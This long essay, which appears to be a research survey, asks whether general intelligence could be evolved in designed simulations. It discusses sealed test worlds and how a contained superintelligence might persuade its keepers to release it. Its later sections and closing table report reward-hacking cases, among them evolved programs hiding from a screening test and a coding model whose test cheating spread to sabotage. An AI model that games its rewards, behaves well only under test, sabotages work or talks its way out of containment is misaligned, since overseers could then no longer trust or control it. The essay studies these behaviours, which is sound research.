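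This evidence covers only evolution after the common ancestor, which already had neurons. It also doesn't rule out that all these lineages inherited some lucky feature from that ancestor. Eyes, for instance, evolved many times in different forms, but they all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. No octopus or crow has reached human-level intelligence. That step may be hard, or humans may have got there first and taken the niche that another species would have filled. The brains of these animals may also work in ways that don't extend much further, just as a chess program's methods don't extend to most other tasks.

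The timing of human evolution helps a little with these gaps. Call a step hard if it would typically take longer than a planet's whole habitable lifetime. The chance of completing n hard steps in a row by time t is then proportional to t^n. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, with perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left. Among planets where intelligence evolves in time, the share on which it appears at least that early is

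(4.5 / 5.6)^n

With seven hard steps, this probability is about 21%, so Earth would be slightly unusual. With a hundred, it is less than one in a billion. Human evolution therefore probably did not depend on a hundred improbable steps. It may well have depended on a few, but we cannot tell from the timing how improbable each one was. A step that would normally take a trillion years looks much like one that would take ten billion, because on every planet with observers it happened in time.

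Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not refute it. They think the amount of computation required is a more serious obstacle to repeating evolution.

### Whether suitable worlds are rare

Even with unlimited computing power, a designer would need to know what kind of world to build. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020) that suitable worlds may be rare. Ngo calls this the hard paths hypothesis. On this view, small improvements in most worlds lead training towards narrow skills, and training gets stuck there even if a generally intelligent agent would score higher.

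Ngo argues that most training environments may not lead to general intelligence, and much of the evidence comes from the history of AI. Researchers once expected that mastering chess would require general intelligence, and later had similar hopes for other games, but the programs that mastered chess, Go and StarCraft could do little else. Human evolution did produce general intelligence, but this doesn't refute Ngo, because only intelligent beings can ask how they evolved, and they would find that evolution had succeeded in their case however rarely it does so. Ngo also lists many features of human life that may have been necessary for general intelligence to evolve, including large groups, long childhoods, nimble fingers, cooked meat and a voice capable of speech.

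Ngo proposes a thought experiment in which another species is given as many neurons as humans have, without added weight or energy use, and its brain evolves for a hundred million years while its body stays the same. Ngo expects that most species would become better at what they already do but never reach advanced mathematics, because they live alone, have no use for language or cannot handle tools.

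David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton made nearly the opposite case in *Reward Is Enough* (2021). They proposed that a sufficiently good learner, trying to increase its reward in a sufficiently rich world, would develop general intelligence without separate rewards for each ability. A squirrel that tries only to get enough food needs many abilities, because it has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, climb, allow for the seasons and deal with rival squirrels.

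The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Silver and colleagues mainly describe which abilities the highest reward would require, and don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need to acquire them. Ngo accepts that general intelligence might score best in many worlds, but doubts that training would find it. The Polyworld agents that simply ran straight ahead illustrate his doubt on a small scale. The claim about reward is also hard to test, because a defender can always blame a failure on a world that wasn't rich enough or a learner that wasn't good enough.

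One reader of Ngo's essay objected that nobody had failed to master Go for lack of a good simulator, and that researchers still had plenty of games that their agents played badly. Ngo replied that the argument was mainly about the coming decades, and asked whether researchers with algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times the computing power would know what to train on. But Ngo agreed that the language model GPT-3, released that year, was evidence that the environment mattered less than Ngo had supposed.

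### Selecting for values

An intelligence that evolved in simulation would have goals that also evolved, and its designer could shape them only indirectly. Chalmers finds this especially worrying because creatures that evolved to maximise their own reproduction are unlikely to defer to another species. Chalmers also would not expect people to survive in the long run if a very powerful system valued scientific progress and was merely indifferent to them.

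Chalmers suggests selecting for certain kinds of action, so that only programs that behave well reproduce. This may work, but selection acts only on what the programs do during the test, as it did with Ofria's digital organisms. A program that helps others because it values them would reproduce as often as one that helps only in order to reproduce, but the second would lose its reason to help when the simulation ended.

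Chalmers also proposes creating the first such systems in a sealed virtual world, where people can study them before deciding whether to let them out. A perfect seal is impossible, because the system is useful only if people can observe it, and what they observe can influence them. A superintelligent system could offer to cure diseases or persuade its keepers in some subtler way. Chalmers therefore also wants to keep information from leaking in. A system that had read human texts could infer a lot about human psychology, and even one that had not might find clues in the design of its world. Chalmers concludes that such a world could not hold a superintelligence that wanted to leave, but would still be safer than a robot body for earlier, weaker systems.

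### Testing minds in sealed worlds

Jake Cannell developed a more detailed version in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022). Cannell expects advanced AI to resemble the human brain and to learn most of its values while growing up. The aim is to find designs that learn to care about what others want, or about increasing their power to get it, much as people can learn altruism.

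Small societies of these agents would grow up in what Cannell calls simboxes, historical or fantasy worlds with no computers and no sign that they are simulated. Magic would replace technology, so the agents could still make discoveries and acquire dangerous powers. Panels of people would judge how well each agent serves the other agents' interests, using tools to read its thoughts. The agents would never see their scores, so they could not learn to please the judges.

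In the most demanding test, one agent gains power over its whole world. It can sacrifice its own life to bring back all the others and give them lasting power, or it can rule forever to their detriment. Cannell would also take the other agents, including those who had died, out of several such worlds and ask which world they would choose to live in.

A selfish agent has good reason to be kind if it expects a god to reward kindness after death, so Cannell wants simulated worlds without religions of that sort. This is the same problem as reward-seeking in training, where an agent behaves well to get a reward from the grader.

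In *Blog post review* (2022), Bayesian Investor found the idea promising but doubted that it would be affordable. Simulating a village might be enough to reveal a psychopath, but a larger society would be needed to show how an agent treats outsiders. An agent in a world that seems small may also never become as ambitious as it would in ours, while one in a world that seems large may try to use a planet's worth of computing power. The simulation could not provide that, and the failure could reveal to the agent that its world is not real.

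Copying human altruism may be harder still. People learn much of it, but inborn tendencies guide that learning, and evolution may have taken half a billion years to find them. Finding substitutes for these tendencies by trial and error would take a great many simulated worlds. Cannell estimates that 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents at once, but only if the agents share most of their memories and skills, which makes it harder to compare different kinds of mind. A reader of the review added that the test is informative only if the agents have humanlike companions, which researchers would not have at the start.

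Hiding the scores from the agents also solves only part of the problem. The developers still see the scores and keep the designs that do well, so selection favours whatever makes a design look kind to the judges, even though no agent is trying to impress them.

### Starting from human text

General-purpose AI has so far come from training models to predict text rather than from simulated evolution. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or word fragments, which Cotra equates to about 100 human lifetimes of experience at reading speed. Developers added reinforcement learning later.

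Human writing contains much that evolution and culture took a very long time to produce, so a model that learns from it doesn't need to repeat the process. Language, for example, is hard to evolve from scratch because speaking and listening are each useless without the other. One of Ngo's readers suggested that such obstacles may explain why evolution took so long, and Ngo accepted that AI trained on text would avoid them.

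The success of these models supports the general argument that engineers could create intelligence without extraordinary difficulty. It provides little evidence about whether they could evolve it from nothing, because nobody has run a search on anything like the scale that Shulman and Bostrom describe. It also doesn't refute Ngo, because although text has turned out to be a very good training environment, only a species that was already intelligent could have written it.

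Training on text also makes the sealed worlds harder to build. Chalmers and Cannell both rely on the system knowing little or nothing about the people outside, but a language model has read about people, computers and simulations before its first test. Keeping human writing out would mean giving up the training method that has worked.

As developers came to rely more on reinforcement learning, the supply of good environments became a practical concern. Redwood Research doubted that better environments would push progress above its existing trend. They could still be important, because that trend may depend on a steady supply of them.

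In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that imitating people cannot take AI far beyond what people already know, and that the most useful human data is running out in fields such as mathematics and coding. They want agents to learn continuously from the results of their own actions. Rewards would be based on measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, instead of a person's opinion of a proposed action. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and produced 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

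Unlike a proof checker's verdict, heart rate is only a proxy for what the user wants, and an agent could lower it in ways that don't help the user. Silver and Sutton suggest that users' feedback should adjust which measurements count. This would help when users notice a problem, but it would also make their satisfaction part of what the agent learns to increase.

Silver and Sutton's proposal avoids much of the computation that simulation requires, because an agent that acts in the real world does not need simulated physics, just as evolution did not. But such an agent cannot fit a billion years of experience into one year. They point out that trials of a new drug still take time, and they think this delay could limit how quickly AI improves itself.

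## Does a designed world return its designer's assumptions?

The agents that Silver and Sutton propose would learn from a world that nobody designed. A simulation has a designer, and critics of artificial evolution have long suspected that it can only hand the designer's own ideas back. Their argument has three premises:

1. The designer chooses the score, the world's rules, the range of variation and the conditions of testing.
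2. Selection can spread only traits that occur, and only because of how they affect the score in that world.
3. Whatever follows from the designer's choices was already in them.

The weak conclusion is that the traits that evolve depend on the designer's choices. This requires only that the designer controls the environment and that selection works through it. The strong conclusion is that nothing appears that the designer did not put in. This also requires that the consequences of a choice are already "in" the choice. "In" could mean that the consequences follow from the choice, as a theorem follows from Euclid's axioms even if Euclid never thought of it, or that the designer deliberately put them there, as a conjuror puts a rabbit in a hat.

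The strong conclusion, that evolved traits are already in the simulation, can be read in two ways. It could mean that the traits follow from the program as theorems follow from axioms, which is true of every computer program and tells us little about designers. It could also mean that designers knew of the traits or intended them, and experiments can refute that claim.

### Intentions and culture

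Hayles argues in *The Power of Simulation* that human intentionality "infects the creatures" Sims evolved and leaves a permanent trace. Sims decided what to score, which programs to eliminate and which to turn into pictures. Audiences cheer the winners and laugh at the losers. Hayles thinks they are partly right to see goals in the creatures' behavior, because Sims designed the creatures and the video to invite that interpretation. Creatures that strive and beat their rivals also fit one of the most familiar stories in Western culture.

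This supports the weak conclusion, but Hayles does not hold the strong one. The same essay describes creatures that could move by hitting themselves with their own paddles because of a fault in the simulated momentum. It adds that a creator relies on such creatures to find solutions "that have not occurred to him".

The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich studied artificial life researchers, mainly at the Santa Fe Institute, for *Silicon Second Nature* (1998). According to Times Higher Education's *Scientists who need to get ALife*, Helmreich thinks the "possible biologies" of artificial life reflect the scientists' culture. A designer could therefore build in assumptions without knowing it.

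An ethnography can show that researchers share certain ideas, but testing whether those ideas shaped the results requires changing the design and running the simulation again. In Polyworld, most of the cannibals disappeared when Yaeger corrected how newborns got their energy, though they might have looked like the product of a grim view of nature.

In *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments*, Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock (2000) accept that a simulation's results follow from its premises, but point out that how they follow is not obvious. The results are in the premises as a theorem is in its axioms, so a simulation can teach its designer something, but only about what the premises imply. Avida, for example, can show what happens if simple functions are useful on the way to a complex one, but biologists have to determine whether nature offers such useful steps.

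Pablo Funes, who evolved structures made of Lego bricks, gives a different reply in *Surprise in Design*. An expert system for engineers contains rules that people invented for dividing up a task. Funes argues that a program that works from physics is less bound by human culture, because nobody invented the rules of physics. His evolved structures had an "alien look", and two other researchers cited them as an example of a surprise that leaves people completely taken aback.

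This is a good answer to Helmreich. Culture may explain why somebody wants a bridge without explaining the shape that evolves. But simulated physics is partly artificial, because a programmer has to choose the time steps and write the collision code. Some of Sims's swimmers moved in a very alien way because of accumulated rounding errors. A form's strangeness is evidence that the designer did not foresee it, but gives no reason to think it would work outside the simulation.

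### The no-free-lunch theorem

A mathematical version of the argument starts from a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They considered searches that check the scores of candidates one at a time, never repeating a candidate. They proved that all such searches have the same chance of finding a high scorer in a given number of checks, averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates.

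The mathematician Ronald Meester (2009) gives an example with three candidates, a, b and c. Each scores 0 or 1, so there are eight ways to assign the scores. A search checks two of the candidates and succeeds if it finds a 1. A search that always checks a and b fails only when both score 0, which happens in two of the eight cases, so it succeeds in three quarters of them. A search that picks two candidates at random does better when only c scores 1 and worse when only a or only b does, but its average success rate is also three quarters.

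Averaging over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates amounts to giving each candidate an independent random score, so the scores already found don't help predict the rest. Häggström, in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (2007), compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a shuffled, face-down deck, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other.

William Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of an intelligent agent's work. In a 2002 book, he applied the theorem to natural selection. He argued that selection can do no better on average than blind guessing, which would never find a working genome. If selection does succeed, he argued, somebody must have matched the fitness function to the search, and finding the right match is at least as hard as the original problem.

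Häggström replies that similar genomes tend to have similar fitness, so real fitness is nothing like a shuffled deck. If it were, changing one letter of a person's DNA would be as bad as writing a whole new genome at random, and at the rate humans mutate, none of us would be alive. Häggström sees no need for a designer to explain this similarity in fitness, since similar causes usually have similar effects.

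In a simulation, though, the designer supplies this kind of order, by copying it from nature or by building it into the score, as Thompson had to do for the tone circuit. The theorem therefore supports the weak conclusion, because a search beats guessing only where the scores have structure it can use, and in an artificial world much of that structure comes from the designer.

### Measuring what a search was given

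Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks later proposed a way to measure this help. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, compare a search's chance of success, q, with the chance p of a baseline, normally blind guessing:

active information = log₂(q / p)

Each bit stands for a doubling of the chance of success. In one of their examples, someone has eight tries to open a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. With 100,000 combinations, the chance is 8 in 100,000. Knowing that every digit is even leaves only 3,125 combinations, which raises the chance to 8 in 3,125. That is 32 times as high, so the hint is worth log₂ 32 = 5 bits. A false hint can be worth a negative number of bits.

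Dembski and Marks credit these bits to the programmer, who builds knowledge of the problem into the search. Dembski's *Nature's Missing Law of Information* presents a 2025 monograph whose subtitle, *Search Processes Only Redistribute Existing Information*, is the strong conclusion in its most general form.

But their own formulas show that the number does not always measure knowledge. When success is rare, making Q guesses instead of one adds about log₂ Q bits. Somebody who guesses 1,024 times therefore scores about 10 bits higher than somebody who guesses once, without knowing any more about the lock.

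Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, make a related point with a simple model of evolution. An organism with a 1,000-letter stretch of DNA compares its sequence with the 3,000 that differ by one letter and moves to the fittest. After one move, it has the best possible sequence if it started with that sequence or one letter away from it, so its chance of success is 3,001 times that of a single random draw. This advantage is about 11.6 bits, even if the fitnesses are completely random.

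Guessing 3,001 sequences at random would do about as well, so these 11.6 bits reflect only the number of sequences examined. Structure matters more when the organism makes many moves. If fitness rises smoothly towards the best sequence, about 1.2 × 10^107 starting points could lead there within 49 moves, or about 356 bits. Only about 17 of those bits come from examining neighbours along the way.

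Felsenstein and English attribute the smoothness in nature to ordinary physics, in which most parts of a system affect one another only weakly. They leave the question of whether somebody designed the laws of physics to cosmologists. This answers Dembski's argument about biology but helps less with a simulation, because a programmer chose its physics.

Supporters of the measure also point out that good searches are rare. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) proves that at most a fraction 2^−b of possible search strategies gain b bits or more, so no more than about one in a thousand gains 10 bits. But Felsenstein and English have objected to a similar theorem by Dembski, Marks and Winston Ewert. They point out that most of the "searches" it counts don't take fitness into account, and some move toward lower fitness. Any process that tends to keep fitter variants is already rare in that collection,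 whether or not anybody chose it.

A high score is therefore evidence against the baseline of blind guessing, but it does not show whether a programmer's foresight, a smooth landscape or a lucky bug produced the results. *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning* (2022) makes this explicit by treating active information as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, a standard statistical comparison between two hypotheses.

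The word "information" can also mislead. Dembski's earlier measure rated orderly, improbable outcomes as highly complex. *An Algorithmic Information Theory Critique of Statistical Arguments for Intelligent Design* (2009) notes that the established theory rates the same outcomes as simple, because it measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that could produce it.

### Three bits for EQU

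The experiments on EQU provide real figures for the formula. With all nine bonuses, 23 of 50 populations (46%) evolved it. If we take the EQU-only runs as the baseline, where none of 50 did, the baseline rate could be as high as about 5.8% (the 95% upper bound), so

active information ≥ log₂(0.46 / 0.058) ≈ 3 bits

The smaller bonuses therefore made EQU at least about eight times as likely. The 46% also comes from only 50 runs, and allowing for that uncertainty lowers the minimum to about 2.5 bits. We can't calculate a maximum from these data because the true rate without the smaller bonuses could be extremely low.

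The estimate of how much information the bonuses added depends heavily on the baseline. With the full set of bonuses, 46% of populations evolved EQU. When the researchers removed only one or two of the smaller bonuses, 34% did, so the full set added about 0.4 bits relative to those runs. The estimate rises to about 88 bits if the baseline is a single random guess at the shortest known EQU program, which has 19 instructions from a set of 26 and so a 1 in 26^19 chance of being guessed.

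Even the figure of 88 is not a proper measurement, because an unknown number of other programs also perform EQU. *Once again, desperately dissing Avida* (2014), on The Panda's Thumb, makes this objection to a critique by Ewert, a former student of Marks. The 23 successful populations each evolved a different program, and none was the one the researchers had written by hand.

The researchers chose the bonuses, and the three bits show that the bonuses mattered, but not that the researchers supplied the programs. EQU first appeared between 51 and 721 mutational steps after the ancestor, by routes nobody had planned.

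Mind Matters' *Can computers simply evolve greater intelligence?* argues from the control that if EQU evolves only in the right environment, somebody must design that environment, so design "can be moved, but not removed". The article is right that the researchers wrote the ancestor's copying routine themselves. But an environment can have a necessary feature that nobody designed, such as the slope a river needs to flow. The environment also did not have to be exactly right, since EQU evolved under all 36 tested combinations of missing bonuses.

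A stronger criticism concerns the size of the bonuses. The smallest bonus in the original experiment doubled a program's speed. In *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, Nelson and Sanford ran Avida with mutations that changed fitness by about 7.5% or less, and no new logic functions evolved. This result further supports the weak conclusion and is a reason for caution in applying Avida's results to organisms in which most mutations have small effects.

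### Whether a designed simulation can be undirected

Meester agrees with Häggström that the no-free-lunch theorem is irrelevant to biology, but thinks it exposes a problem with simulations. Suppose a program searches for the word YES and earns 1 point for the correct first letter, 2 for the second and 4 for the third. A total of 5 means the first and third letters are right, so the program keeps them and changes the second. The program soon finds YES because the programmer built that word into the scoring.

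Meester calls such a simulation "intrinsically teleological", or aimed at a goal, and says the same of Avida. A simulation can be aimed at a goal even if its route there is unpredictable. For example, nobody can predict which letter of YES the program will get right first, but it is still aimed at spelling YES. Darwinian evolution has no goal, so Meester concludes that such simulations cannot show how complex features arose in nature.

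In *Simulation of biological evolution under attack, but not really*, Blancke, Boudry and Braeckman reply that Meester confuses a designed simulation with a goal-directed process. Programmers have goals, but a simulated process remains undirected as long as its mutations are undirected. If a designed model could not represent an undesigned process, weather forecasts would be useless too.

The comparison with YES is also imperfect because the score for YES reveals the letters of the answer, while Avida's score depends only on whether an output is correct and contains none of the instructions that produce it. Meester is still right that Avida cannot show that nature rewards intermediate steps.

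### The cases side by side

The experiments in the earlier sections test the two conclusions better than any single number does. "Unknown" in the last column means that no test of the trait in another setting was found.

| Case | What the designer fixed | What selection exploited | How people noticed | What repaired it | Whether it carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's walkers | Average speed in a short trial | Falling over | Watching the creatures | Letting bodies collapse before scoring | Unknown |
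| Thompson's tone circuit | One chip in one laboratory | The chip's electrical quirks at normal temperatures | Holding cells constant and heating the chip | Thompson proposed varying chips and temperatures | Mostly to another part of the chip, but not to 43 °C |
| EQU in Avida | Bonuses for nine functions | Overlap between easy and hard functions | Records of every birth | None needed, but EQU never evolved without the smaller bonuses | Unknown |
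| Avida's screening test | The same test inputs every time | Not copying when those inputs appeared | Copying speeds rose again | Tracking speeds in the main world | No, programs copied quickly outside the test |
| Polyworld's cannibals | Free starting energy for newborns | Eating offspring | Watching the colonies | Making parents supply the energy | Unknown |
| Gupta's box-pushers | Rough ground, a box and limited time to learn | Bodies that are easy to control | Training them on new tasks | None needed | Yes, on seven of eight tasks |
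| Tryon's rats | Errors in one maze | Attention to position, and perhaps temperament | Tests on other tasks | None | Partly, to similar mazes |
| CoastRunners | Points for targets that reappear | Circling past three targets | Watching the boat | OpenAI suggested human demonstrations | Unknown |
| CoinRun | A coin always at the right-hand end | Running right | Moving the coin | Moving it in 2% of training levels | Dodging hazards did, but seeking the coin did not |
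| Hide-and-seek | Boxes, ramps and points for staying hidden | Boxes as cover, and a flaw that let seekers ride them | Watching the games | Hiders learned to lock the boxes | Slightly, on three of five tasks |
| AlphaEvolve's triangle problem | Straight lines between plotted points | Lines that dipped below the true curve | A score better than the theoretical minimum | Lines based on a proven inequality | No, it gained nothing under the new lines |
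| Anthropic's coding model | Tests that known tricks could pass | Cheating | Planting the tricks, then testing other tasks | Permission to cheat, which reduced wider misbehaviour | Yes, to sabotage, but hardly at all in two open models |

In seven of these twelve cases, the trait became rarer or disappeared after somebody changed the environment. This happened to the falling walkers, EQU, the programs that hid from Avida's test, the cannibals, the CoinRun agent's habit of running past the coin, AlphaEvolve's dipping lines and the coding model's sabotage. Because these are experiments, the weak conclusion is well supported. Lenski and colleagues checked it especially directly in Avida, where they calculated that 20 of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU would have been harmful if EQU had earned no bonus.

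Designers do not choose every part of an environment, however, and the parts they did not choose also shape which traits evolve. Thompson did not choose the stray electrical effects that the circuit used, and Layzell did not choose the radio waves from nearby computers. Anthropic's researchers chose the coding tests, but the link between cheating and sabotage probably came from the human writing that the model had learned from.

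The strong conclusion is false if "put in" means intended or foreseen. Baker's team expected hide-and-seek to end when the hiders locked away the ramps, but the seekers then began to surf on boxes. Nobody knows how often such surprises happen, but one clear case is enough to refute the claim that nothing unforeseen ever appears.

Surfing was in the simulation all along in the theorem sense, because the physics allowed it. But a defender who relies on that sense gives up the idea that a designed world returns its designer's assumptions. Baker's team had assumed that a locked ramp was useless to the seekers, and Sims had assumed that a creature must walk or crawl to cover ground. Each simulation followed its designer's rules and produced behavior that contradicted what the designer believed about them.

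The strong conclusion is partly right, because the designer does limit what can appear. No run can evolve a move that its encoding lacks, and the original POET stopped producing new challenges until its designers widened its range of landscapes. Such limits can still allow far more possibilities than anyone could examine. An Avida genome of 50 instructions has about 5.6 × 10^70 possible versions, and each population that evolved under the full set of bonuses produced about 12 million.

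The last column of the table also reflects the designer's choices. Traits tended to carry over when the designer had varied the relevant conditions from trial to trial. In CoinRun, the hazards varied but the coin's position stayed fixed, and only the skill at dodging hazards carried over. Thompson's circuit and Gupta's creatures fit the same pattern.

Sabotage by Anthropic's coding model does not fit this pattern. No reward had favoured it, so it is not clear that varying the coding tasks would have prevented it. Telling the model that it was allowed to cheat did reduce the sabotage, so the wording of the instructions was as much a part of the environment as the tests were.
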